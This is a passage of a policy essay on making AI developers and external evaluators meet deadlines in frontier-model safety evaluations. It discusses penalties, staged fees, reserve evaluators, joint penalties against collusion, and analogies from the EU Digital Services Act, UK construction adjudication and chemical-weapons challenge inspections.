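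The penalty for lying should also be higher than the penalty for being late. Otherwise, a developer that has missed a deadline risks little more by handing over the wrong model. Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's handling of catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the maximum penalty is the same as for missing an audit. In the EU, the same 3% maximum applies to misleading information and failure to give access, but the Commission can set a higher fine for the more serious conduct.

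Employees may be the most likely to know about a hidden version. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against staff whose jobs cover critical safety incidents if they report violations of the Act with reasonable cause. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A developer can also hide a model by using it only inside the company. Illinois requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A regulator could learn from these summaries that an important model exists before the developer offers it for sale, but the summaries depend on the developer's own account.

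### Would developers comply in form only?

This is the most realistic of the three objections, because Microsoft's case closely resembled it. In March 2005, the company told the Commission that it was "in full compliance" with the 2004 decision. It had drafted licences and written technical documents, but the documents were incomplete and the licences were too expensive. Microsoft took another two and a half years to comply fully.

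A developer could claim to have complied with an access order after opening a login that allows only 10 requests a minute, or after supplying thousands of pages that don't answer the evaluator's question. The penalty should therefore continue until the evaluator or a technical referee confirms that the access meets the order. If the penalty stopped as soon as the developer claimed to have complied, the developer could avoid several days of penalties by providing a broken login.

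The Commission also refused to credit Microsoft for offering to apply its lower prices retroactively, because it thought the old prices had probably already discouraged rivals from taking licences. Similarly, a developer should not be able to cancel a penalty by backdating its access or offering extra testing time later, because people were using an untested model in the meantime. But the Commission did take the lower prices into account from the day they applied. An AI regulator could also reduce the daily sum when a developer supplied a partly usable model, which would give the developer a reason to improve access before it could comply with the whole order.

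## Penalties and orders for evaluators, and for both parties at once

On the illustrative figures, a penalty of $8 million a day offsets the average developer's gain from stalling. The same penalty would use up an evaluator's whole $2 million fee in six hours. Rules for evaluators therefore can't rely on large fines, and which tool works depends on why the evaluator is late.

### Why an evaluator might delay

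The best-documented pressure on evaluators is a shortage of staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have usually crossed paths with the AI companies, so few skilled people have no connection to them. Developers can make the shortage worse by giving short notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, which is too little time to hire and vet a tester. An understaffed evaluator is delaying strategically only if it accepted work it knew it could not finish on time.

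The wish to please a client is also documented, mostly in other fields. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research in which such incentives biased financial auditors' findings toward what management wanted. It also cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud while auditing it. Neither example involves delay, but delaying a report is a smaller favour to the client than falsifying it, and much harder to prove. If the model is already on sale, an evaluator could claim to be still checking an alarming result until the developer has replaced that version.

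Some evaluators also have industry ties that could lead them to favour a competitor. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. NPR reports that METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators who used to work for an AI company may hold shares they cannot yet sell. An evaluator with shares in one developer could profit when a rival's launch is delayed, but there is no public evidence that anyone has delayed an evaluation for this reason.

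Evaluators could have three other motives for delay, though these are only possibilities so far. An evaluator that bills by the day earns more by working slowly. One that can delay a developer's launch could demand money or deeper access, which would be hold-up. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may believe that every extra week benefits the public. Financial penalties will do little to deter such a researcher, so requiring written reasons for any extension is a better safeguard.

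### Fees paid by stage and damages for lateness

A fixed fee removes the reward for working slowly, and paying it in stages keeps some of the evaluator's money at stake at each step. In the running case, the illustrative $2 million could be split into $400,000 at the start of testing, $600,000 with the first results, $600,000 with the draft and $400,000 with the final findings. A neutral third party should hold the money and release it when the evaluator delivers the agreed work. Otherwise the developer could withhold a payment until the evaluator softened the draft.

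The drawback is that the evaluator pays for every extra test itself, perhaps $100,000 a day in staff time, so it may skip a follow-up that an odd result calls for. The contract could provide a daily payment for extra tests that the referee approves.

Agreed damages are a sum, fixed in the contract, that the evaluator owes for each day it is late. At 1% of the fee, they come to $20,000 a day on the illustrative figures. If the evaluator could make an extra $15,000 of profit a day by lending its testers to another client, the damages would exceed that profit. Agreed damages can therefore deter an evaluator from taking on too much work.

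The damages an evaluator pays for delay can't match the harm to the developer. Under a release gate, each day of delay costs the developer $10 million, 500 times the $20,000 the evaluator would owe. An evaluator that threatened a week's delay would risk only $140,000 to extract the $35 million that the threat might be worth.

Making the evaluator liable for the full loss would not solve this. One day of lateness would cost it five times its fee, and few evaluators would sign such a contract. Full liability would also stop deterring delay almost immediately. An evaluator with $5 million in reserves would owe all of it after half a day, and further lateness would cost it nothing.

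Hold-up is easier to prevent by removing the reward. The contract or the law could void any fee increase agreed after the evaluation window opens, unless the referee approves it, and let the developer recover the increase later. A developer desperate to launch might still pay, but it would have good reason to reclaim its $35 million once the model was on sale. An evaluator that expects this has little to gain from threatening delay.

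These financial tools have little effect on an evaluator that works for free, as METR and Transluce do. A regulator would instead need to target the evaluator's reputation or licence, or replace the evaluator.

### Reserve evaluators and unfinished work

A reserve evaluator is a second body that the parties name at the start, clear through the security checks and brief on the test plan. How much it weakens a hold-up threat depends on how quickly it could finish the work. On the illustrative figures, if the reserve needed three calendar days, switching would cost the developer $30 million, so the developer would never pay more than that to avoid a week's delay. If the reserve needed two weeks, switching would cost $140 million and the threat would be as strong as before.

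The developer could also hire two evaluators to run the full test at the same time. Under a gate, this would be cheap insurance, since the second fee of $2 million is less than five hours of profit. It would put more strain on the supply of evaluators, though, and giving another organization access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak.

A developer might use the reserve to get rid of a strict evaluator just before a bad finding. For this reason, only the referee or regulator should be able to order a replacement, and the first evaluator should remain free to publish what it found.

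The reserve evaluator can finish quickly only if it receives the first evaluator's work. A duty to hand over unfinished work would cover the test software, the raw results and a list of the tests still to run. The first evaluator could deposit copies with the referee each week, so that on day 18 it could not withhold most of the evaluation as leverage. Private test questions should go to the reserve evaluator in confidence and never to the developer.

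### Licences and compliance orders

The threat of losing accreditation can't deter an evaluator that has none. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, head of the assurance firm BABL AI, as saying that clients can't tell from outside whether a company is equipped for this work. Fathom is a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators and sponsored California's SB 813, so it has an interest in promoting this view, but nobody seems to dispute it.

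The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require evaluators to hold a licence that they could lose. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risk, which is closer to a continuing audit than to a test of one model. The bill was pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

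Unlike the laws already in force, the bill sets deadlines for evaluators. A licensed evaluator would have to report at least every six months. After a developer described how it would fix a problem, the evaluator would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. It would also have seven days to file a supplementary report after determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The last deadline is weak because the seven days begin only when the evaluator makes that determination.

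The two parties would face different sanctions. A developer that failed to give timely access could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. On the running case's illustrative figures, that is only a quarter of what the average developer gains by stalling. The bill's enforcement provisions set no fine for a late evaluator, but the licensing rules must require the government to revoke the licence of an evaluator that has failed to comply with its obligations.

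Read literally, the bill could put an evaluator out of this business for delivering a report one day late. A regulator would probably be reluctant to do that, especially if there were only a handful of licensed evaluators, and a sanction that nobody expects the regulator to use deters very little. The bill does leave room for milder "corrective action" in the detailed rules. These could start with a public record of late reports, then bar the evaluator from taking new clients for six months, and remove the licence only after repeated or deliberate delay.

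**Compliance orders** work well when the evaluator already has what the regulator wants. It is easy to check whether an evaluator has handed over its raw results by noon on Friday, but ordering it to finish three weeks of testing by then will produce a thin report. The FRONTIER Act would let the government require a licensed evaluator to prepare an assessment report, including one to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The government could probably use this power to bring in a second evaluator if the first one stalled.

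### When a penalty buys a clean report

Suppose a test on day 19 suggests that the model can help with a cyberattack, and the evaluator needs five more business days to be sure. Without an extension, the delay would cost the evaluator $140,000 in agreed damages and about $500,000 in staff time, nearly a third of its fee on the illustrative figures. Reporting the result as "inconclusive" would cost it nothing. Larger damages make that option more tempting, and under full liability the extra week would cost $70 million.

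Penalising an evaluator for lateness tends to favour the developer. An alarming report usually takes longer to finish than a clean one, because it leads to questions, repeat tests and arguments over wording. An evaluator that wants to be sure of meeting its deadline therefore has a reason to find no problems.

Immunity for good-faith work is the most direct protection. An evaluator should owe nothing for extra days spent confirming a result it described in writing before the deadline, even if the result is a false alarm. The immunity should not cover an evaluator that used the extra days to demand money.

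The FRONTIER Act contains a different kind of immunity, which would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. It would not cover a developer's claim for sales lost through a late report, because no catastrophe caused the loss. An evaluator could then be sued for being slow but not for missing a danger, which is the wrong way round. The bill partly corrects for this by requiring the government to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it verified proves inadequately safeguarded, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

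There is a good case for some immunity of this kind. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators, and Brown wants insurance designed for the profession. But a law that protects evaluators who miss dangers should also protect evaluators who take longer to look for them.

The second protection is to move the evaluator's due date when access was late, as the model timetable does, and to charge no damages in the meantime.

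### Paying evaluators through a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for each of the top companies. At the illustrative fee of $2 million, each top company's annual contribution would buy 5 to 25 full evaluations. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

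A fund would help with several causes of delay. An evaluator would no longer please its funder by delaying a bad result. The fund could keep a reserve evaluator on retainer and pay for approved extra tests without asking the developer. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period, so that none depends on one company for long. But a new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems and so may miss its first deadline.

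A developer would still control access under a fund, so it could pay its contribution on time and open the login 15 business days late. If contributions were voluntary, the developer could also threaten to stop paying when the fund chose an evaluator the developer disliked. A legal duty to contribute would remove that threat.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also warns against developers choosing their evaluators but favors compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own capital on the risk assessment. An insurer covering a model already on sale would want to learn of problems early, provided it could raise the premium or demand repairs. This incentive would be weaker if the worst damage far exceeded the sum insured, because the insurer would not have to pay for the excess.

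### Penalising both parties

If a regulator can't tell who caused a delay, it can charge both parties, with each sum scaled to what that party gains from the delay. Equal sums don't work because the developer gains much more than the evaluator, so a sum large enough to deter the developer would ruin the evaluator. Scaling requires estimating those gains, but even a rough estimate is better than charging both the same amount.

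The other choice is whether to charge only the party at fault or both parties regardless of fault. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) gave the classic argument for charging everyone. It considers people who work together when an outsider can see the result but not how hard each person worked. Suppose an extra hour's work by either of two partners adds $100 to their joint income and costs that partner $60 in effort. If they split the income equally, each would get only $50 for the hour, so neither works it, even though it would produce a net gain of $40. Both would have the right incentive only if each received the full $100 from any extra hour, which is impossible because there is only $100 to share.

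Holmström's solution lets the partners keep their shares if their joint result reaches a target and takes the money from all of them if it doesn't. A partner who slacks therefore risks losing a whole share. An outsider has to take the forfeited money, because the partners would otherwise divide it among themselves afterwards and the threat wouldn't deter slacking.

In an evaluation, the regulator can be that outsider. It can check whether the findings arrived by day 20 without knowing whose staff were slow, so a joint penalty avoids a long argument about fault. The penalty also gives each party a reason to help the other. For example, the developer might fix the evaluator's broken login on a Sunday.

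Holmström's partners dislike effort, but they all want the result. A developer that is selling a model it believes to be faulty doesn't want the result, so a shared penalty deters it only if the penalty exceeds what the delay is worth to it. An evaluator that is sure the developer will miss the deadline also has no reason to prepare its own tests on time, because it will pay the penalty either way. Honest accidents would trigger the penalty as well.

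### Stalling to hurt the evaluator, and stalling together

The table applies four rules to two cases involving a model already on sale. In the first, the developer stalls to put the evaluator at risk of a fine. In the second, the developer and evaluator agree to delay together. All figures are illustrative, and dollar amounts are per day. The average developer gains $4 million by stalling, and an evaluator that bills by the day makes $20,000 in profit by joining in. Under the fault-based rule, the developer has a 50% chance of paying if the evaluator complains, and each party has a 10% chance if nobody does. Under the other rules, payment is automatic.

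| Penalty | Developer stalls alone | Both agree to delay |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 each, whoever is at fault | Developer gains $3.98 million; evaluator loses $20,000 | Together they gain $3.98 million |
| $5 million each, whoever is at fault | Developer loses $1 million; evaluator is ruined | Together they lose $5.98 million |
| Developer $10 million, evaluator $50,000, only if at fault | Developer loses $1 million on average; evaluator pays nothing | Together they gain about $3 million on average |
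| Developer $5 million, evaluator $25,000, whoever is at fault | Developer loses $1 million; evaluator loses $25,000 | Together they lose about $1 million |

A fault-based rule protects an innocent evaluator but does not stop collusion, because the regulator relies on one party to accuse the other. The automatic scaled penalty stops collusion but also charges an innocent evaluator $25,000 a day, or $750,000 over 30 days, which is more than a third of its fee.

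If both parties are penalized for delay, the developer could use the evaluator's penalty as leverage. It might offer to open access tomorrow if the evaluator drops its tests of the safeguards. A developer that knows of a fault gains $8 million a day from delay, so it could pay its own $5 million daily penalty, keep $3 million and wait for the evaluator to give in. An evaluator could also run late deliberately to cost the developer $5 million a day for a competitor's benefit.

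When the developer and evaluator collude, it hardly matters how the penalty is divided between them, since the developer can secretly reimburse the evaluator. The total penalty has to exceed their combined gain. The regulator could also reward an evaluator that confesses, but the developer could easily outbid a reward equal to the evaluator's full $2 million fee, since it makes that much from half a day of stalling. An employee who knew about the collusion might be more willing than the evaluator to report it.

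The best rule is probably the automatic scaled penalty with an exemption for a party that promptly reports the other. But colluding parties could exploit a simple exemption by agreeing that the developer will report the evaluator. The evaluator would then pay $25,000 a day, while the developer paid nothing and kept earning its $4 million.

The exemption should therefore apply only if the report leads to action that ends the delay. If the developer reports the evaluator, the reserve evaluator takes over and receives the unfinished work. If the evaluator reports the developer, the regulator issues an access order and the developer keeps paying until the access works. A false accusation would then end the delay that colluding parties want to prolong. This rule is meant for models already on sale, because before release, a release gate already makes delay expensive for the developer.

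### How the Digital Services Act divides the duties

The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates both sides of an independent audit. The largest online platforms must undergo an audit at least once a year at their own expense, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the platform and its auditor must work together.

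| Matter | Platform | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | Describes its internal controls, systems and decision-making | Analyses the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion and designs its methods |
| Access | Opens data, systems, staff and premises "without undue delay" | Requests data through agreed contacts |
| Help | Supplies the necessary resources and explanations | Adapts its methods if it has reasonable doubts about what it receives |
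| Timetable | Agrees start and end dates in writing | Agrees the same dates |
| Report | May not interfere | Writes it, and explains why if it cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance |

The platform must cooperate promptly, and the auditor must give an independent, well-supported opinion. The audit must last long enough to support that opinion, and a platform's first audit report must be complete within a year of the start of the period it covers. The regulation sets no fine for an auditor that misses the agreed date, so the consequences of lateness depend largely on the contract, which must include a procedure for settling disputes.

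Auditors do have a duty to answer the authorities. Under Article 67 of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, the Commission can require an auditor to give information about a suspected infringement within a reasonable period, and can back a formal decision with periodic penalties. National regulators can also demand information from auditors "without undue delay", according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. These powers don't penalise a late audit report, but they would help an investigator who suspected that a platform had withheld access, because the auditor would have to produce its side of the correspondence.

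The rule on disclosing the contract would be the most useful one to copy for AI evaluations. The platform and the auditor must attach their agreement, including the dates, to the audit report, and the report must state any changes they made along the way. Under such a rule, readers of an AI evaluation would see how much testing time the developer promised and how much it gave, even if neither party wanted to mention it.

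## What to do when a deadline is missed

When a party misses an evaluation deadline, someone has to decide what happens next while there is still time to test the model. Under a private contract, this can be a referee the parties named at the start. A referee can move dates, order access and award the charges set in the contract, but only a regulator can impose a periodic penalty or restrict sales.

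### The enforcement sequence

| Business days after the missed deadline | Step | Who decides | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Record the breach and ask both parties for reasons | Referee | An entry in the shared log or a failed access test |
| 2 | Reasons due | Referee | Dated records; silence counts as having no reason |
| 3 | Decide provisionally who is responsible | Referee | Records that make one account more likely; no proof of intent |
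| 3 | Order the missing step, due on day 5 | Referee, or the regulator if there is one | The step is still missing and the party is able to take it |
| 6 | Start the periodic penalty | Regulator | The party has not obeyed the order |
| 10 | Bar new customers, or bring in the reserve evaluator | Regulator for the model; referee for the evaluator | Continued disobedience, after a short hearing |
| 20 | Suspend sales | A senior panel at the regulator | Continued disobedience, after a full hearing |

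The early steps need little evidence because a mistake in them does little harm. Recording a breach doesn't assign blame. The referee asks both parties for reasons even if only one missed the date, because an evaluator that never returned a security form may have caused the developer's delay. The referee can also issue the order without deciding who is at fault, because the evaluator needs a working login either way.

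Suspending sales affects many customers, so the panel should make that decision, rather than an official who has spent a month arguing with the developer. But the panel should not demand proof that the model is dangerous, because the missing evaluation may be the only way to get that proof.

The European Commission could not follow this timetable today, because it has no clear power to impose daily penalties and must give a developer at least 21 days to reply before fining it.

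### Deciding now and correcting later

British construction law has relied on quick, provisional decisions since 1998. Under the *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996*, either party to a construction contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The contract must be designed to get the adjudicator appointed and the dispute referred within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days from receiving the referral notice to decide, according to i-law's *Adjudication in Construction Law*.

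The adjudicator can take up to 14 more days if the party that brought the dispute consents. A longer extension requires both parties to agree after the dispute is referred, so a powerful client can't write a slower timetable into the contract. The losing party must comply with the decision until a court, an arbitrator or a settlement finally resolves the dispute. Adjudicators can investigate on their own initiative and are not liable for mistakes made in good faith.

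The construction industry uses this procedure heavily. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) counted a record 2,264 referrals between May 2023 and April 2024. In its survey of people who work in adjudication, 52% said that none of their adjudicated disputes had gone on to court or arbitration in the past year. Courts usually enforce adjudicators' decisions. In 219 reported judgments since October 2011, the specialist court enforced 77% of decisions in full and 3% in part. These figures cover only cases in which someone resisted payment, so they probably understate how often losing parties comply.

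Cases often take longer than the 28-day limit. Only 16% of survey respondents said that their cases typically finished within it, while 48% said 29 to 42 days and 32% said longer. Respondents most often blamed complexity, but 24% named the parties' behaviour. The survey had only 166 respondents, mostly recruited through professional networks, and many of them earn their living from this work.

Even a 28-day decision would be too slow for an AI evaluation, since a 20-business-day window lasts only 28 days. But a referee who only has to decide who was late and what happens next can work faster. For small construction claims, one professional body offers a procedure in which the adjudicator gives a brief decision within 14 days, without a site visit.

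Speed matters more than finality here because a later tribunal can correct a wrong charge but can't restore lost testing time. Long deliberation also keeps a finished model off the market if there is a release gate. If the model is already on sale, customers keep using it untested. A presentation by King, Cope and Churcher (2026) in *Adjudication Update* describes adjudicators as "paid to make a decision in time", not to get it right.

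That attitude is acceptable only for reversible decisions. A referee who orders access through an insecure connection can't recall a leaked model, and a wrongly suspended developer may lose customers for good. For such orders, the referee or regulator should require stronger evidence or choose a milder measure.

A quick decision also has to be fair. King and colleagues discuss a 2025 case in which the court made allowance for the "rough and ready" nature of adjudication but said it would still step in if the process had been unfair, for example if the adjudicator had decided a point the parties had no chance to address. An AI referee should therefore show each party the other's reasons before deciding, even if that leaves only a few hours to reply.

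Parties often challenge the adjudicator's authority. The adjudicator Jonathan Cope faced such challenges in 21 of the 39 cases he took past the early stages. Thirteen of these challenges were to his right to hear the case at all, and he rejected nine of those. An evaluation contract should let the referee rule on such objections within the normal time limit, so that raising one does not suspend the deadline.

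Suspicion of bias is harder to deal with. King and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that 40% of users had at least once suspected an adjudicator of bias, mostly because of the adjudicator's relationship with a party or its representatives. The problem could be worse in AI, where most experts have some connection to the companies. The parties should choose the referee from a published list, with all interests declared, before any dispute arises.

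### Inspections timed by the hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and sets some deadlines in hours. A member state that suspects another of breaking the ban on chemical weapons can request a "challenge inspection" by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The table gives the treaty's main time limits, taken from the text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. "Arrival" means the inspectors' arrival at the country's point of entry.

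| Time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The OPCW's Director-General acknowledges it |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors will visit |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The state has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 72 hours after reaching the site | If there is still no agreement, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final |
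| 108 hours after arrival | The state gives access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the inspectors return to base | They submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |

The inspected state gains little by refusing to agree on a perimeter. Its own proposal becomes final after 72 hours, but that proposal must include the whole area the inspectors asked for, and the state must still give them access by hour 108. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the state must also start recording every vehicle that leaves the site, which makes it harder to remove evidence while the two sides negotiate. In an AI evaluation, a preservation order could serve the same purpose from the day a developer misses its deadline.

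The state may protect secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. A developer with a genuine security objection could similarly offer testing on its own premises instead of a remote connection.

The treaty is weaker once the inspectors are inside, because they still have to negotiate how much they may see and cannot stay beyond 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees. A state could therefore use up the inspection time in negotiation, much as a developer can use up an evaluation window. The inspectors' main protection is that their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

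Nobody knows whether a state would obey these time limits. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. When states suspected the use of chemical weapons, notably in Syria, they asked for other kinds of missions. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but we can't tell from this record.

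A challenge inspection can begin only if one government accuses another, which probably helps explain why none has begun. Evaluators may be just as reluctant to accuse a developer whose next model they hope to test. The enforcement sequence should therefore start automatically when the log shows a missed deadline.

### Making the regulator's threats believable

A regulator can enforce a deadline only if the developer believes the regulator will act. In the running case, the average developer with a model already on sale expects $6 million a day if it finishes the evaluation, and $10 million a day if it stalls and the regulator doesn't suspend the model. On these illustrative figures, the threat of suspension deters stalling only if the developer thinks suspension is more than 40% likely. If hospitals, schools and government offices use the model every day, the developer may reasonably doubt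 that suspension is that likely.

A ban on new customers is a more credible threat. If the ban cost the developer $5 million a day, it would do better to finish once it thought the ban was more than 80% likely. Making the ban automatic could make it that likely. But the ban would not persuade a developer that knows its model is faulty to finish, so the regulator still needs the power to suspend sales.

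The law can make both threats more believable by setting the sanctions and their start dates in advance. After the required hearing, a sanction would begin unless the regulator published a waiver with reasons and an expiry date. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them. The law could also let hospitals and other essential users keep the model for a limited time, so that their needs aren't a reason to impose no restriction at all.

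The developer also has bargaining power because the regulator depends on it for information. The OPCW has a similar problem, since its inspectors need visas, entry points and radio frequencies from the states they might inspect. The treaty requires states to make these arrangements, but the OPCW reported that by May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated points of entry and 107 had provided no record of radio frequencies.

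An AI regulator should require its own standing arrangements before a model goes on sale, including a tested login, cleared staff and a named contact who can answer at short notice. It could also receive some records directly. The European Commission's procedural rules let it set how, and for how long, companies share information with it in real time through a software connection. If the Commission used this power to monitor the evaluator's access, it could see when the login had failed without asking the developer.

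Appeals can also undermine an order. In the Microsoft case, the Commission held off enforcing its order for nine months, until a court refused to suspend it. Under the AI Act's procedural rules, a court can suspend payment of a fine, but this also pauses the Commission's five-year period for collecting it, so the delay does not let the developer escape payment.

An access order should remain in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it, and a neutral third party should hold any disputed money. The court could decide urgent requests within five business days and consider only whether the regulator had the power to act, treated both sides fairly and risked irreversible harm. In British construction cases, the specialist court already gives enforcement judgments within weeks, according to Lord Justice Coulson, quoted in King's College London's *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United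 Kingdom* (2022).

### When the regulator is late

A regulator can also cause delay. It may be short of staff, or it may put off a decision to avoid criticism for blocking a popular model or leaving a dangerous one on sale. The Commission sets deadlines for developers, but its procedural rules set no deadline for deciding a case beyond the limitation periods of five to ten years. The Convention, by contrast, sets its inspectors a deadline for each report.

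If a referee or regulator misses the date for a provisional decision, the missing step should automatically fall due two business days later, and the evaluator should get its lost testing days back. The model should not be approved just because an official was slow. Under a gate, these rules would be hard on a developer that had done nothing wrong, so either party should be able to bring in a substitute referee immediately.

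Extensions need limits because an official who wants to avoid an argument can keep granting them. The rules should list the acceptable grounds, such as a newly discovered security flaw or an alarming test result, and exclude staff shortages and reviews that a party could have finished earlier.

The regulator should publish each decision within a few days, leaving out trade secrets and details that could help someone misuse the model. Developers and evaluators would then learn which excuses the regulator accepts, and outsiders could see whether it met its own deadlines or treated large companies more leniently.

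### A case, day by day

Suppose a release gate applies and the contract gives the evaluator 20 business days from Monday 1 June, so the findings are due on Friday 26 June. The developer plans to launch on Monday 29 June. The figures are illustrative, and the dates ignore public holidays.

On day 1, the evaluator's login fails at 9:00. The referee records the breach and asks both parties for their reasons by day 3.

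On day 3, the developer asks the referee to excuse the delay, blaming a security review that found the evaluator's test computers can reach the open internet. The evaluator replies that it sent a full description of its computers on 8 May and heard nothing until 28 May.

On day 4, the referee refuses to excuse the delay. The security problem is real, but the developer had the description for almost three weeks and could have finished its review before the window opened. The referee orders access by day 6 on an isolated computer at the developer's offices, so that the developer doesn't have to open an unsafe connection. If the flaw had been impossible to find before 29 May, the developer would have owed no charge, but the evaluator would still have got its lost days back.

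The access works on day 6, so the developer has obeyed the order and no periodic penalty starts. It owes the evaluator the contract's charge for five lost business days, which comes to $500,000 if the charge covers $100,000 of staff time a day. The referee makes no finding of intent. The lost week costs the developer $70 million in sales, so it had little reason to stall.

On day 7, the evaluator asks for ten more business days, which would move its due date from day 20 to day 30. It wants five to replace the days it lost, two to adapt its tests to the isolated computer, and three because two of its testers have moved to another project.

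On day 9, after hearing from the developer, the referee grants seven of the ten days. The evaluator gets the five lost days because the developer caused the delay. It also gets the two days for adapting its tests, because the developer's late review made that work necessary. Its records show that a similar change took two days last year. The referee refuses the other three days because staffing is the evaluator's responsibility. The evaluator can recall its testers or borrow some from the reserve evaluator.

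The findings are now due on day 27, Tuesday 7 July, and the developer can launch the next day. That is nine calendar days late and costs the developer $90 million. Granting all ten days would have delayed the launch until Monday 13 July and cost another $50 million.

If the model had already been on sale, the developer would have gained an expected $28 million from the first week's delay, so its excuse would deserve more suspicion. The referee could still make the same provisional decisions, because none of them depends on intent. It should also order the developer to keep its internal messages about the security review for a later investigation. The evaluator would report what it had found by day 20 and deliver the rest on day 27. If the evaluator had still lacked access on day 7, the periodic penalty would have started, and on day 11 the developer would have had to stop taking new customers.

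A later review might reach a different conclusion. Suppose a tribunal finds in September that the evaluator's computers were online, contrary to its description of 8 May. The tribunal can order the evaluator to repay the $500,000, but it can't restore the developer's lost sales. Waiting until September to decide who was at fault would have cost the developer far more.
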